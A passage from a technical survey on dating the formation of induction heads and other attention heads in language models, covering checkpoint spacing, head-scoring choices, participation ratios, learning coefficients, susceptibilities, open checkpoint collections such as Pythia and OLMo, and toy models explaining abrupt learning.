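Sometimes the interval has no useful lower end. OLMoE already has at least five heads above 50 at its earliest public checkpoint, so its induction heads formed within the first 20 billion tokens. If a model never passes the criterion, as happened with some of the smaller Pythia models in Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task, we can conclude only that the change did not happen before training ended.

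The date of a peak or low point is uncertain across two checkpoint gaps, the one before the most extreme score and the one after it. On Pythia's official checkpoints, the dip that Dahiya and Blondin found in the 160M model is deepest at step 2,000. They also tested a separately trained copy of the model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the dip, and its lowest point was at step 2,850. These dates are compatible because, if accuracy falls and rises only once, a lowest score at step 2,000 means the true minimum could be anywhere between the neighboring checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 3,000. The two runs may also differ, so the finer checkpoints cannot be used to correct the official date.

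### The best head, the top 2 percent or one fixed head

A model has many heads, so a researcher has to choose which heads' scores to plot. Aoyama and colleagues plot the highest score in the model at each checkpoint, which may belong to different heads at different times. Yin and Steinhardt plot the mean of the top 2 percent of heads. Xu's table for L4·H4 follows one head throughout.

These choices can give different dates even with the same criterion. The table shows invented prefix-matching scores for three heads.

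| Tokens (billions) | Head P | Head Q | Head R | Best head | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, the best-head curve puts formation between 1 and 2 billion tokens, while the mean puts it between 4 and 8 billion because it stays low until several heads have formed. A researcher who picks the strongest head in the finished model and follows it back through the checkpoints would choose Q and also get 4 to 8 billion. The best-head curve is the right one for dating the model's first induction head, but it can't show that P later loses the function, because Q takes over as the best head.

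Following a head back from the finished model also leaves out heads like P, so the function seems to appear later than it did. Xu chose L4·H4 for its high score in the finished model, so dating induction from that head may miss others that did it earlier.

The number of heads in the top 2 percent also varies between models, from one of 48 in Pythia 70M to about 20 of 1,024 in Pythia 6.9B. The average score of 20 heads will probably rise more gradually than the score of one head, even if each of the 20 forms just as quickly. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints per model and found that the mean induction score rose sharply at around step 1,000 in all of the Pythia models. The function-vector score climbed slowly from around step 16,000 to the end of training, so the date assigned to that change depends largely on the choice of threshold.

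### Linear and logarithmic axes

Head formation, which papers often describe as abrupt, looks more or less abrupt depending on the horizontal axis. L4·H4's main rise is between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens. On a linear axis covering all 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training, this interval takes up 1.7 percent of the width, so the rise looks almost vertical. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, it takes up 15 percent, and the rise looks like a slope.

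The effect reverses later in training. The stretch from 100 to 200 billion tokens takes up a third of the linear axis but only 6 percent of the logarithmic one. A linear axis therefore makes early changes look more sudden than a logarithmic axis does, and late changes more gradual.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a change look sudden. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads classed as sinks rises from 7 percent at 117 billion tokens to 70 percent at 264 billion, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. These checkpoints are adjacent on Xu's logarithmic grid but 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's entire training. The change might have taken that whole interval or a small part of it, and Xu acknowledges that a different grid could make it look sharper or smoother.

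The number of tokens a score takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its final value is the same whatever axis the plot uses, but it too is known only to within the checkpoint spacing. On Pythia's regular grid, a rise that takes 20 steps looks the same as one that takes 900 if both fall between the same two checkpoints.

The choice of unit, steps or tokens, matters as well as the scale. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models with smaller batches, induction heads formed after more steps but fewer tokens.

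### The participation ratio

All of these methods require a researcher to name a function before looking for it. Other measures detect that a head is changing without testing for a particular function. Xu uses one called the participation ratio, which measures how varied a head's output is.

Xu runs the 2,000 induction sequences through a checkpoint and records the head's output at the second A in each of them. In Pythia 1B, each output is a list of 256 numbers, so the result is a table with 2,000 rows and 256 columns. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of this table measure how far the outputs extend in each of up to 256 independent directions. Xu turns their squares into shares that sum to one and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

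$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The result is roughly the number of directions the head uses. If the output is always the same, one direction has a share of 1 and the ratio is 1. If the outputs are spread equally over 20 directions, the ratio is 20. Shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give a ratio of 2.8. "Participation ratio" more commonly refers to $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which gives 2.7 for the same shares, so values from different papers may not be comparable.

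A head that ignores the content of a sequence produces much the same output every time, so the ratio stays low. If the head starts attending to a particular token, its output varies with that token and the ratio rises. In L4·H4, the ratio rises from 2.6 to 27.4 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, before the head's induction selectivity crosses 50.

Xu puts this lead at a factor of about 12 by comparing 0.54 with 6.29 billion tokens. But the checkpoints only place each event within an interval. The ratio rose between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, and selectivity crossed 50 between 1.07 and 6.29 billion, so the lead could be anywhere from a factor of 2 to 47.

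It is also unclear whether the early rise has much to do with induction. At 0.54 billion tokens, L4·H4's selectivity ratio was 0.2, so the head gave the induction target only a fifth as much attention as the comparison positions. The head's participation ratio then fell by half before reaching its maximum of 48 at 6.29 billion tokens. The head may well have responded to something else in the text first and begun performing induction later.

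Xu reports that the participation ratio rose no later than induction selectivity in all ten final induction heads examined across the three models. But Xu chose these heads because they had become induction heads, so the result doesn't show how often a rising ratio leads to induction. The ratio also rises in heads with other functions. In previous-token heads it rises at about the same checkpoint as the attention pattern, and in attention sinks it rises two to four checkpoints earlier. A high ratio doesn't always mean that a head has learned something. In Pythia models, first-layer heads start with a ratio of about 60 because their random attention is spread over many tokens, and the ratio then drops to between 2 and 30 during training.

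To keep such heads from dominating the ranking, Xu adds up the ratio over the whole run:

$$I = \sum_t \max(\text{PR}_t - 1,\, 0)\; \Delta \log(\text{tokens}_t)$$

A head with a lasting rise gets a higher total than one that starts high and soon drops. Even so, attention sinks and heads in the first two layers rank above induction heads in the models with about a billion weights, so Xu still needs the selectivity screen to identify a head's function.

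The best evidence for the participation ratio comes from a much smaller model. Xu trained a transformer with 51 million weights on simple stories, mixed with texts that state a secret code and later ask for it. In one training run, four heads in the first layer stood out by their participation ratio at around step 800, just as the model began to answer correctly. At step 4,000, ablating these four heads reduced accuracy from about 96 to 20 percent, while ablating four others in the same layer had no effect. The ratio identified heads that the model relied on, but in this run it didn't do so before the new ability appeared. The method also isn't fully independent of the task, because Xu measured the outputs at the position where the model has to recall the code.

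### The refined local learning coefficient

The participation ratio describes a head's output. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure of the head's weights instead. The paper's measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions. Roughly, it measures how precisely a head's weights have to be set for the model to keep its current loss.

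To define it for one head, hold all other weights in the model fixed. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of the head's weights for which the loss changes by less than $t$. The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how fast this volume shrinks as the tolerance gets smaller:

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If the loss rises quadratically in each of $d$ directions, the coefficient is $d/2$. A direction in which the weights can change without affecting the loss adds nothing. For example, a head with ten weights and four such directions would have a coefficient of 3 rather than 5. A low coefficient means that the head's weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss, so it takes less information to specify a head that works equally well.

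Nobody can calculate this volume directly for a real head. Wang and colleagues estimate the coefficient by changing the head's weights in small, partly random steps, with a penalty that keeps them close to their original values $w^*$, and recording how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*) \right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ text samples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the random steps favour weights with a low loss. Repeating this for every head at many checkpoints gives one curve per head.

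Wang and colleagues studied a model that is tiny by current standards, with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads, without MLPs. They trained it for 50,000 steps. The 16 curves, one for each head, start out alike and then diverge. When they sorted the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the functions they had established by other methods: two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and 11 "multigram" heads, which memorise common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. In the second layer, heads that had memorised more combinations had higher coefficients. The induction heads had lower ones, as expected for a simple rule that works for any token.

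The measure can also distinguish heads of the same kind. Wang and colleagues call it "refined" because it can be restricted to one part of the model, to one kind of data, or to both. At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. Ablation supported this difference, since removing that head did the most damage to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

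In another experiment, they replaced the ordinary training text with text generated by a one-layer model, which contains only the simpler patterns such a model can learn. The coefficients on this text began to fall below those on ordinary text at about the time the previous-token heads were developing. The decline was especially large in the first layer's multigram heads, which led the team to a circuit that nobody had described before. These heads lost some of their simple combinations and began to supply information to multigram heads in the second layer, including one that matches nested brackets.

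The numbers may be unreliable because the estimator assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. No one knows the true coefficients for a transformer, and Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the values. The clustering also uses curves from the whole run, so it can't identify a future induction head at an early checkpoint. A match between clusters and functions is also less impressive with 16 heads than it would be with several hundred.

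### Susceptibilities

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) later examined the same small model token by token. It uses a measure called susceptibility, which Baker and others had introduced earlier that year. The method again makes small random changes to one head's weights, but susceptibility measures whether the changes that raise the model's overall loss also raise the loss on a particular token. If they do, the susceptibility is negative and the head probably helps to predict that token. If they tend to lower the loss on that token, the susceptibility is positive and the head works against the prediction. Up to a constant factor, susceptibility approximates how much the head's refined coefficient would change if that token became slightly more common in the same context.

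The model has 16 heads, so each token in a text has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Wang and colleagues reduced these values to two-dimensional maps at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, placing tokens close together if they depend on the heads in similar ways. Tokens that induction can predict were still mixed with the others at step 9,000 but had separated by step 17,500, along a direction that depends strongly on the previous-token, current-token and induction heads.

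Since earlier studies had already followed the induction circuit in this model, it is possible to compare dates.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score of the induction heads | Mostly between about steps 8,500 and 17,500 |
| K-composition | Gradual rise from about step 2,000, with a change of slope near step 8,500 |
| Susceptibility for induction tokens | Slow rise from about step 2,000, rapid shortly before step 10,000 |

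K-composition, which is computed from the weights, measures how strongly an induction head's keys draw on the part of the residual stream where a previous-token head writes. By this measure, the connection between the two heads began to form thousands of steps before the induction heads attended reliably to the right tokens. Formation dates of step 2,000 and step 10,000 could therefore both be correct for this circuit, because they refer to different parts of the process.

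Wang and colleagues also found a group in the maps that they had not looked for. It contained tokens in long runs of spaces, arranged roughly by how many spaces came before them. The model apparently counts spaces, but the researchers could not trace this ability to a small set of heads. The maps are limited evidence, since reducing 16 dimensions to two can distort distances.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies susceptibilities to a public model, Pythia-14M. From 780,000 tokens in context, it finds clusters for patterns such as the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. These clusters group tokens rather than heads, so they do not show when individual heads formed. But Pythia-14M has public checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers could repeat the measurement at different points in training.

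## What Pythia, OLMo and other open checkpoint collections allow

Many open models are released only as final weights, and the first public checkpoint of several others already has induction heads. Collections also differ in whether anyone has repeated the training run and whether the training text is public in its original order.

### Pythia

The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, on the Pile, a collection of English documents. Each run has the 154 checkpoints described earlier, including one after the first step, when the model has trained on 2.1 million tokens.

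All Pythia sizes received the same text in the same order. At step 1,000, a model with 70 million weights and one with 12 billion have trained on identical batches, so a difference between their heads can't come from the data. But if heads form at the same step in every size, the cause could be the amount of training or something in the batches just before that step, and Pythia alone isn't enough to tell which.

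Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000 (1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens). This gap is no wider on a logarithmic axis than the ones before it, since the step number also doubles between the earlier checkpoints, but a lot changes around this time. The induction scores that Yin and Steinhardt measured rose sharply at around step 1,000. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) places the main reorganisation of the unembedding matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions, between step 512 and about step 1,600. Pythia has only one checkpoint inside that window.

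Retraining a small model is one way to fill the gap. He et al. trained four models with 31 million weights on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in Pythia's order. Each run took about 21 hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, a run reaches step 1,000 in about four and a half hours, and a researcher could save a checkpoint every ten steps. This would be a new run, so its dates might not apply to the original Pythia model.

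Pythia is the best collection for dating changes early in training and for comparing models of different sizes. It is much less useful for studying slow changes late in training, because its runs stop at 300 billion tokens, while several newer open models train on trillions.

### PolyPythias and other repeated runs

A date from one training run may not be typical. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine runs of Pythia at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Including the originals, each size has ten runs with 154 checkpoints each.

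Each new random seed changes both the initial weights and the batches. The training software shuffles whole documents before cutting them into sequences, so the seed changes the sequences themselves as well as their order. If a head forms later in one run than in another, the comparison can't show whether the initial weights or the data caused the delay.

On average, runs of the same model size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and the information about grammar and meaning in their internal states developed on similar schedules. But their individual answers differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from about step 10,000. Two models with the same accuracy can get different questions right, which is a good reason not to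 assume that they have the same heads.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, were outliers with sudden spikes in their loss. Anyone averaging formation dates over the ten 410M runs should check how much these two affect the result.

van der Wal and colleagues point out that models begin to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, close to when earlier papers had found induction heads forming. This is a match between dates from different studies, and it is a rough one. Their accuracy tests used steps 512, 1,000 and 3,000 but nothing in between, so the improvement could have begun well before or after step 1,000. PolyPythias has the checkpoints needed for a better test, which would score the heads in all ten runs.

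An older set of repeated runs uses the GPT-2 design. It has ten runs across two sizes, 124 million and 355 million weights, with 600 checkpoints per run. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints of the smaller size from steps 10, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 500, so this set also covers the earliest part of training. Repeated runs of larger models are much harder to find. van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, but the checkpoints are not public.

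### The OLMo family

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data and code of its OLMo models along with the weights. *OLMo* (2024) announced more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, for models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. It also introduced tools for looking up the text a model received at each step. If a head changes suddenly between two checkpoints, a researcher can examine the training batches between them.

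The name "OLMo 1B" refers to more than one model. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) lists step 10,000 of the original at 41 billion tokens. In OLMo 1B-0724, the later version that Xu tested, the same step comes at about 21 billion. The first checkpoint after the start of training therefore comes at about 4 billion tokens in the original and 2 billion in the later version.

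Aoyama and colleagues rejected OLMo because they expected induction heads to form before 4 billion tokens, and they considered Pythia the only family with early enough checkpoints. That was reasonable for the original OLMo but doesn't hold for every later model. Xu dates the induction circuit of OLMo 1B-0724 to 23 billion tokens, long after its first checkpoint. OLMoE's first checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, is too late for dating induction heads, but its run of 5.1 trillion tokens is well suited to studying them after they form.

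Ai2 trained the **OLMo 2** models on sequences of 4,096 tokens from OLMo-mix-1124, a mostly web-based collection. The final step and token counts in Ai2's *OLMo* code repository imply about 2.1 million tokens per step for the 1B model, 4.2 million for the 7B and 8.4 million for the 13B. Unlike the Pythia models, these three have therefore been trained on different numbers of tokens by step 1,000.

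According to the repository, checkpoints are available at least every 1,000 steps, but the main release of the 1B model has much wider gaps early in training. Ai2 released *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* separately to fill them. It has 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000 (about 76 billion tokens). The main release has checkpoints at only four of these steps: 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000.

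The early-training checkpoints come from a rerun that Ai2 started from the same initial weights as the official run. Large training runs are not exactly reproducible, so the two runs drifted apart. Comparing checkpoints from the steps that both runs saved shows how far. If the same heads have similar scores at step 10,000 in both runs, an early date from the rerun probably also applies to the official model. If different heads do induction, the date applies only to the rerun.

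Even this release has no checkpoints between step 0 and 2.1 billion tokens. The 7B model has better early coverage, with public checkpoints at steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000, or about 0.6, 2.5, 2.9, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.2 billion tokens. These date a head that forms between 2.5 and 4.2 billion tokens more precisely than Pythia's checkpoints can, because Pythia has none between 2.1 and 4.2 billion. Pythia is more precise for a head that forms between 0.6 and 2.5 billion.

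A small research budget is enough to study a 7-billion-parameter model. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) used 45 checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B to follow heads that copy a needed fact from far back in the text. Bayram stored the weights as 8-bit numbers so that the model would fit on one graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

OLMo 2 also has repeated runs, but only for the short second stage of training, on higher-quality text. Ai2 continued the 1B model three times from the end of the first stage, each time with 50 billion tokens in a different order. These runs can show whether late data order changes the heads, but all three start with the same induction heads from the first stage. For the 7B model, Ai2 averaged the weights of three such runs. The finished 7B model is therefore not a checkpoint from any one run, and a formation curve should end at the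 last checkpoint before averaging.

Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* model card describes three training stages: 5.93 trillion tokens of general text from the Dolma 3 collection, 100 billion of selected text, and 50 billion for learning to use long contexts. Checkpoints are available from all three, so researchers can test whether heads change when the data or the context length changes. The first stage has no checkpoint between step 0 and step 1,000 (4.2 billion tokens).

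The context length of 65,536 tokens on the model card applies to the finished model, whereas first-stage training used sequences of 8,192 tokens. Three of every four layers can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, so heads in those layers can't do induction over longer distances. A test on a repeated sequence of 100 tokens would not reveal this limit.

Olmo 3 checkpoint names include the step but not the token count, and step numbers restart in each stage, so converting steps to tokens is easy to get wrong. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) puts the end of the first stage at about 10 trillion tokens, while Ai2 puts it at 5.93 trillion.

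Comparisons between families also need care. OLMo 1B has twice as many heads per layer as Pythia 1B and was trained on ten times as many tokens. Either difference, or other details of the design, could affect when or how heads form. Xu nevertheless treats the two models as a test of the training data, because both are ordinary transformers of similar size.

### Other collections

A better way to isolate the effect of a design choice is to change the design and keep the data fixed. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) does this with OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion weights. All trained on the same 140 billion tokens, in the same order and with the same learning rate. The models differ in details that directly affect attention, such as whether several heads share their keys and values, how the model rescales queries and keys, and whether some layers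 attend only to recent text. However, the models occasionally miss different batches, because the training software skips a step when the proposed change to the weights is abnormally large.

OlmPool includes four pairs of models that differ only in their initial weights. Changing these weights shifted the loss by an average of less than 3 percent of its range across the pool, but it shifted scores on some short-context tests by as much as 58 percent of their range. Similar losses are therefore weak evidence that two runs developed in the same way.

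LLM360's Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, has checkpoints about 3 billion tokens apart, which is too far apart to date the first induction heads but close enough for later changes. A related model, Crystal, was trained in separate phases on a mixture of text and code, so the dates of its changes are harder to compare with those of other models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses both, along with Pythia, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and samples them roughly every 20 billion tokens. That spacing is reasonable for abilities that develop over hundreds of billions of tokens, but in Pythia the whole initial rise in induction would fall between the first two samples.

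Several other open models have even fewer early checkpoints. TinyLlama's first is at 10 billion tokens, and SmolLM3's are about 94 billion tokens apart. Researchers could still use SmolLM3's checkpoints to see whether heads change between its three training stages. Ai2 also counts Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as fully open models, meaning their training data, code and weights are public. This definition does not require early checkpoints, so a fully open model can still lack the ones needed to date induction heads.

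The table compares the collections with the most useful checkpoints. Token counts are in billions unless marked otherwise, and "spacing" means the distance between checkpoints soon after the first one.

| Collection | Tokens per step | First checkpoint after step 0 | Spacing | Training data | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, PolyPythias | 2.1 million | 0.002 | Doubling up to 1.07, then about 2.1 | The Pile | Early dates, model size, repeated runs |
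| OLMo 1B (original) | 4.2 million | 4.2 | 4.2 | Dolma | Later changes |
| OLMo 1B-0724 | 2.1 million | 2.1 | 2.1 | DCLM, according to Xu | Heads that form after 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.2 million | 20 | About 20 | DCLM, according to Xu | Changes over trillions of tokens |
| OLMo 2 1B (main release) | 2.1 million | 21 | 21 | OLMo-mix-1124 | Later changes |
| OLMo 2 1B (early training) | 2.1 million | 2.1 | 2.1, up to 76 | OLMo-mix-1124 | Changes in the first 76 billion tokens |
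| OLMo 2 7B | 4.2 million | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.9 up to 4.2, then 4.2 | OLMo-mix-1124 | Early dates in a larger model |
| Olmo 3 7B | 4.2 million | 4.2 | 4.2 | Dolma 3 | Changes between training stages |
| Amber 7B | Files not numbered by step | About 3 or earlier | About 3 | Mostly natural language | Later changes |

### A procedure for dating a head

Before scoring heads, it helps to check which checkpoints exist and whether their files are correct. Ai2's model cards include a few lines of code that list every available checkpoint, which is safer than relying on a stated schedule. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that 10 of 40 checkpoints from BLOOM, a multilingual model, were exact duplicates under different step numbers. A head compared across such a pair would appear not to change between the two steps. The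 study excluded both checkpoints in each pair because there was no way to tell which step number was correct.

Besides duplicates, a collection can contain anomalous checkpoints. In Pythia 1B, He and colleagues found an anomaly in the unembedding matrix at step 116,000. If a head's score drops at only one checkpoint, researchers should check the neighbouring ones before concluding that the head lost its function.

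The next step is to score the heads on a coarse logarithmic grid of checkpoints. For Pythia, steps 0, 8, 64, 512, 4,000, 32,000 and 143,000 are enough to start with. If no head meets the chosen criterion at step 512 but several do at step 4,000, scoring steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 narrows the date as far as the public checkpoints allow. The whole search then uses 10 of the 154 checkpoints. It makes sense to save every head's attention score at each step, not just the highest.

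The same method would make some existing dates more precise. Xu's grid for OLMo 1B-0724 skips from step 5,000 (10 billion tokens) to step 11,000 (23 billion). At Ai2's usual spacing of 1,000 steps, there are five more checkpoints in between. Scoring them would reduce the uncertainty from about 13 billion tokens to about 2 billion.

A coarse grid of checkpoints can miss a head that gains a function and loses it between two of them. Studies of such heads need more checkpoints after the initial rise. He and colleagues used 32 checkpoints for Pythia, 20 of them before step 10,000 and 12 spread over the rest of training. *LensLapse* (2026) presents a browser tool with 38 precomputed checkpoints for a quick first look at a small Pythia model. It shows the most probable token at each layer rather than the behaviour of individual heads, so it can suggest where to look but not which head changed.

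At the earliest steps, the calculations should use 32-bit numbers, as Xu's did for Pythia 1B. Running one or two later checkpoints at both 16 and 32 bits shows when 16 bits is safe. Bayram's 8-bit and 16-bit results agreed, but that doesn't guarantee that 8-bit weights will work near the start of training.

Around Pythia's step 1,000, the choice of score also affects the date. He and colleagues gave Pythia 1B the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The step-1,000 model favoured "is" over the correct "are" when it used its own unembedding matrix, but "are" came out ahead when they applied the finished model's matrix to the same internal state. The internal state already held the relevant information, so tests of the model's answers can give too late a date for the underlying ability. Logit attribution has a similar problem because it uses the same matrix. Prefix matching and selectivity depend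 only on attention, so they are better for dating heads in this period. A researcher who also needs logit attribution can compute it with both the current matrix and the final one.

The last step is to repeat the search over seeds. Evaluating ten PolyPythias runs at ten checkpoints each takes 100 evaluations, fewer than the 154 needed to score every checkpoint of a single run. Because the runs start from different random weights, the fourth head of the fifth layer in one run has no special connection to the fourth head of the fifth layer in another, so heads have to be matched by function.

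If all ten runs change between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000, the changes will appear to happen at the same time even though they may be hundreds of steps apart. Measuring that variation requires new runs with more frequent checkpoints. At the speed of He and colleagues' 31M runs, training ten models to step 2,000 would take roughly 90 hours on one GPU.

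## Why induction heads form abruptly in small models

Researchers can use checkpoints to date the jump in a head's induction score, but not to explain why the score stays flat for so long beforehand. To study this delay, they train very small transformers on artificial tasks that require an induction head and little else. They can then change one part of the model or the data, retrain, and see whether the jump comes sooner or later.

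### Why dependent parts produce a plateau

The induction circuit marks each token with the one before it, matches the current token against these marks, and copies the token with the matching mark into the prediction. None of these operations lowers the loss much without the other two.

A toy calculation shows what follows from this. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for how well the three operations work, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and let the loss depend on their product:

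$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent then increases $a$ at the rate $bc(1 - abc)$. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.01, the rate is about 0.0001, so $a$ hardly changes. If all three start at 0.01, they take 98 units of time to reach 0.5, while the loss falls by less than a quarter. They reach 0.9 only 1.4 units later, and in that time the remaining loss falls by 90 percent.

The length of the plateau depends on how many operations are missing at the start. If one operation works from the start, the other two reach 0.5 after about 4 units. If two work from the start, the last one reaches 0.5 after 0.7 units and has no plateau, because it improves fastest at the beginning.

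### Clamping parts of the circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* uses a version of this toy model, with vectors in place of single numbers, to motivate an experiment on a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Each training sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model has to predict the label that followed that character the first time. There are 50 characters and five labels, and the pairing changes at random from one sequence to the next, so the model can't memorise it.

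The loss first settled at about 0.69, or $\ln 2$, when the model split its probability evenly between the two labels in the sequence. This is better than guessing among all five labels. Then the loss dropped almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. The model also did well on characters that were not in its training data, so it had learned a general rule.

To find out which parts depended on each other, the researchers "clamped" them. Throughout training, they replaced chosen activations with the values a working circuit would produce and let the model learn the rest. Clamping shows which missing parts were slowing down the others, which ablating a finished model does not. In these runs, they left only one second-layer head active.

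| Supplied from the start | Left for the model to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer operation | Matching and copying | A drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
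| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The plateau disappears only when a single operation is left, as in the toy model. In the second row, previous-token attention alone made little difference, because the first-layer head also has to write its output into the residual stream in a form that the next layer can use. The experiments also showed that copying matters, whereas earlier explanations had concentrated on matching and treated copying as easy.

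Slow learning of either matching or copying can delay the drop. When the researchers added more characters, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. With more labels, only copying took much longer. Both changes delayed the drop in the full model. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

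Extra heads also speed up learning, even if the finished model doesn't need them. The full network had eight heads in its second layer. The strongest could solve 98 percent of the sequences alone, and the other seven together did equally well. When the researchers trained the network with only one of the eight active, it learned the task whichever head they chose, but always later than the full network did.

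### What a model learns on the plateau

The idea that induction heads form in stages comes from several earlier experiments. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a two-layer network on sequences of eight labeled items, with 32 possible labels. Before the abrupt jump in accuracy, the network learned to choose at random among the labels in the sequence, without yet attending selectively to the correct one. This raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8.

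Reddy explains the jump with a model that has only three adjustable numbers: $\beta$ for the strength of previous-token attention, $\alpha$ for matching, and $\xi$ for how well the output stage turns a label into a prediction. With $N$ items in the sequence, the right label's advantage over the other labels in the sequence is $z$:

$$y = \alpha \, \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + N}, \qquad z = \xi \, \frac{e^{y} - 1}{e^{y} + 2N}$$

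All three numbers start at zero. While $\alpha$ is zero, so are $y$ and $z$, and changing $\beta$ has no effect. While $\xi$ is zero, changing $\alpha$ has no effect either. Only $\xi$ can begin to grow while the other two are zero, because even attention spread over the whole sequence favours labels that appear in it over labels that don't. As $\xi$ grows, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ begin to have an effect, and both then rise quickly.

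This explanation can be tested with sequences that contain every possible label. No labels are then missing, so the initial gradient on $\xi$ is exactly zero. Reddy trained a reduced network on such sequences, using eight labels. Only two of six runs learned to use the context properly, and the other four drifted slowly towards a worse solution. The full network was also unreliable under this condition. So in this task, the crude strategy helps the induction head form.

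*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) found the opposite effect in a different task. Each training sequence came from a new Markov chain, usually with two or three states. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. The best strategy for predicting the next state is to find earlier occurrences of the current state and count what followed them. A "statistical induction head" does this by spreading its attention over all the matches.

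The transformer began by giving every state the same probability. It then predicted states by how common they were in the sequence, plateaued there for a long time, and finally switched to counting which states had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. When the researchers changed the data so that overall frequencies were uninformative, the plateau shrank and the model learned the counting strategy much sooner, even when tested on the original data. This suggests that relying on overall frequencies had delayed the induction head.

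The two results are compatible if the crude strategy's effect depends on which parts of the network it trains. In Reddy's network, it trained an output stage that the induction head also needs. In the simplified model that Edelman and colleagues analysed, predicting by frequency pushes the first layer to attend to the current token, but induction requires it to attend to the previous one.

The same analysis predicts that the second layer starts to learn its part before the first layer does, though the evidence for this order in the actual transformers was less clear. It also predicts that the first layer, while learning to attend one token back, should also attend three and five tokens back, which doesn't help with the task. Edelman and colleagues found this pattern in their transformers shortly before the loss dropped.

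### How formation time depends on context length

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* derives both the order and the timing for a task with $N$ items, their labels and a final query. The proof begins with a symmetry. Items, labels and position codes are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all the items, for example, leaves the data statistically unchanged. The average gradient therefore has no preferred direction either. If all weights start at zero, they can form only a few fixed patterns, and 19 numbers describe the whole model throughout training. With vectors of length 64, these 19 numbers replace 114,688 weights.

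Only three of the 19 became large in the experiments, and they correspond to the three operations of an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the head formed slightly sooner, so the other 16 were evidently not needed.

The paper counts an operation as formed once its number reaches 0.5, and proves that the three always form in the same order:

1. **Copying** forms first, in a time proportional to $N$. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole context. The right label makes up a share of that average proportional to $1/N$, which is enough to start training the output.
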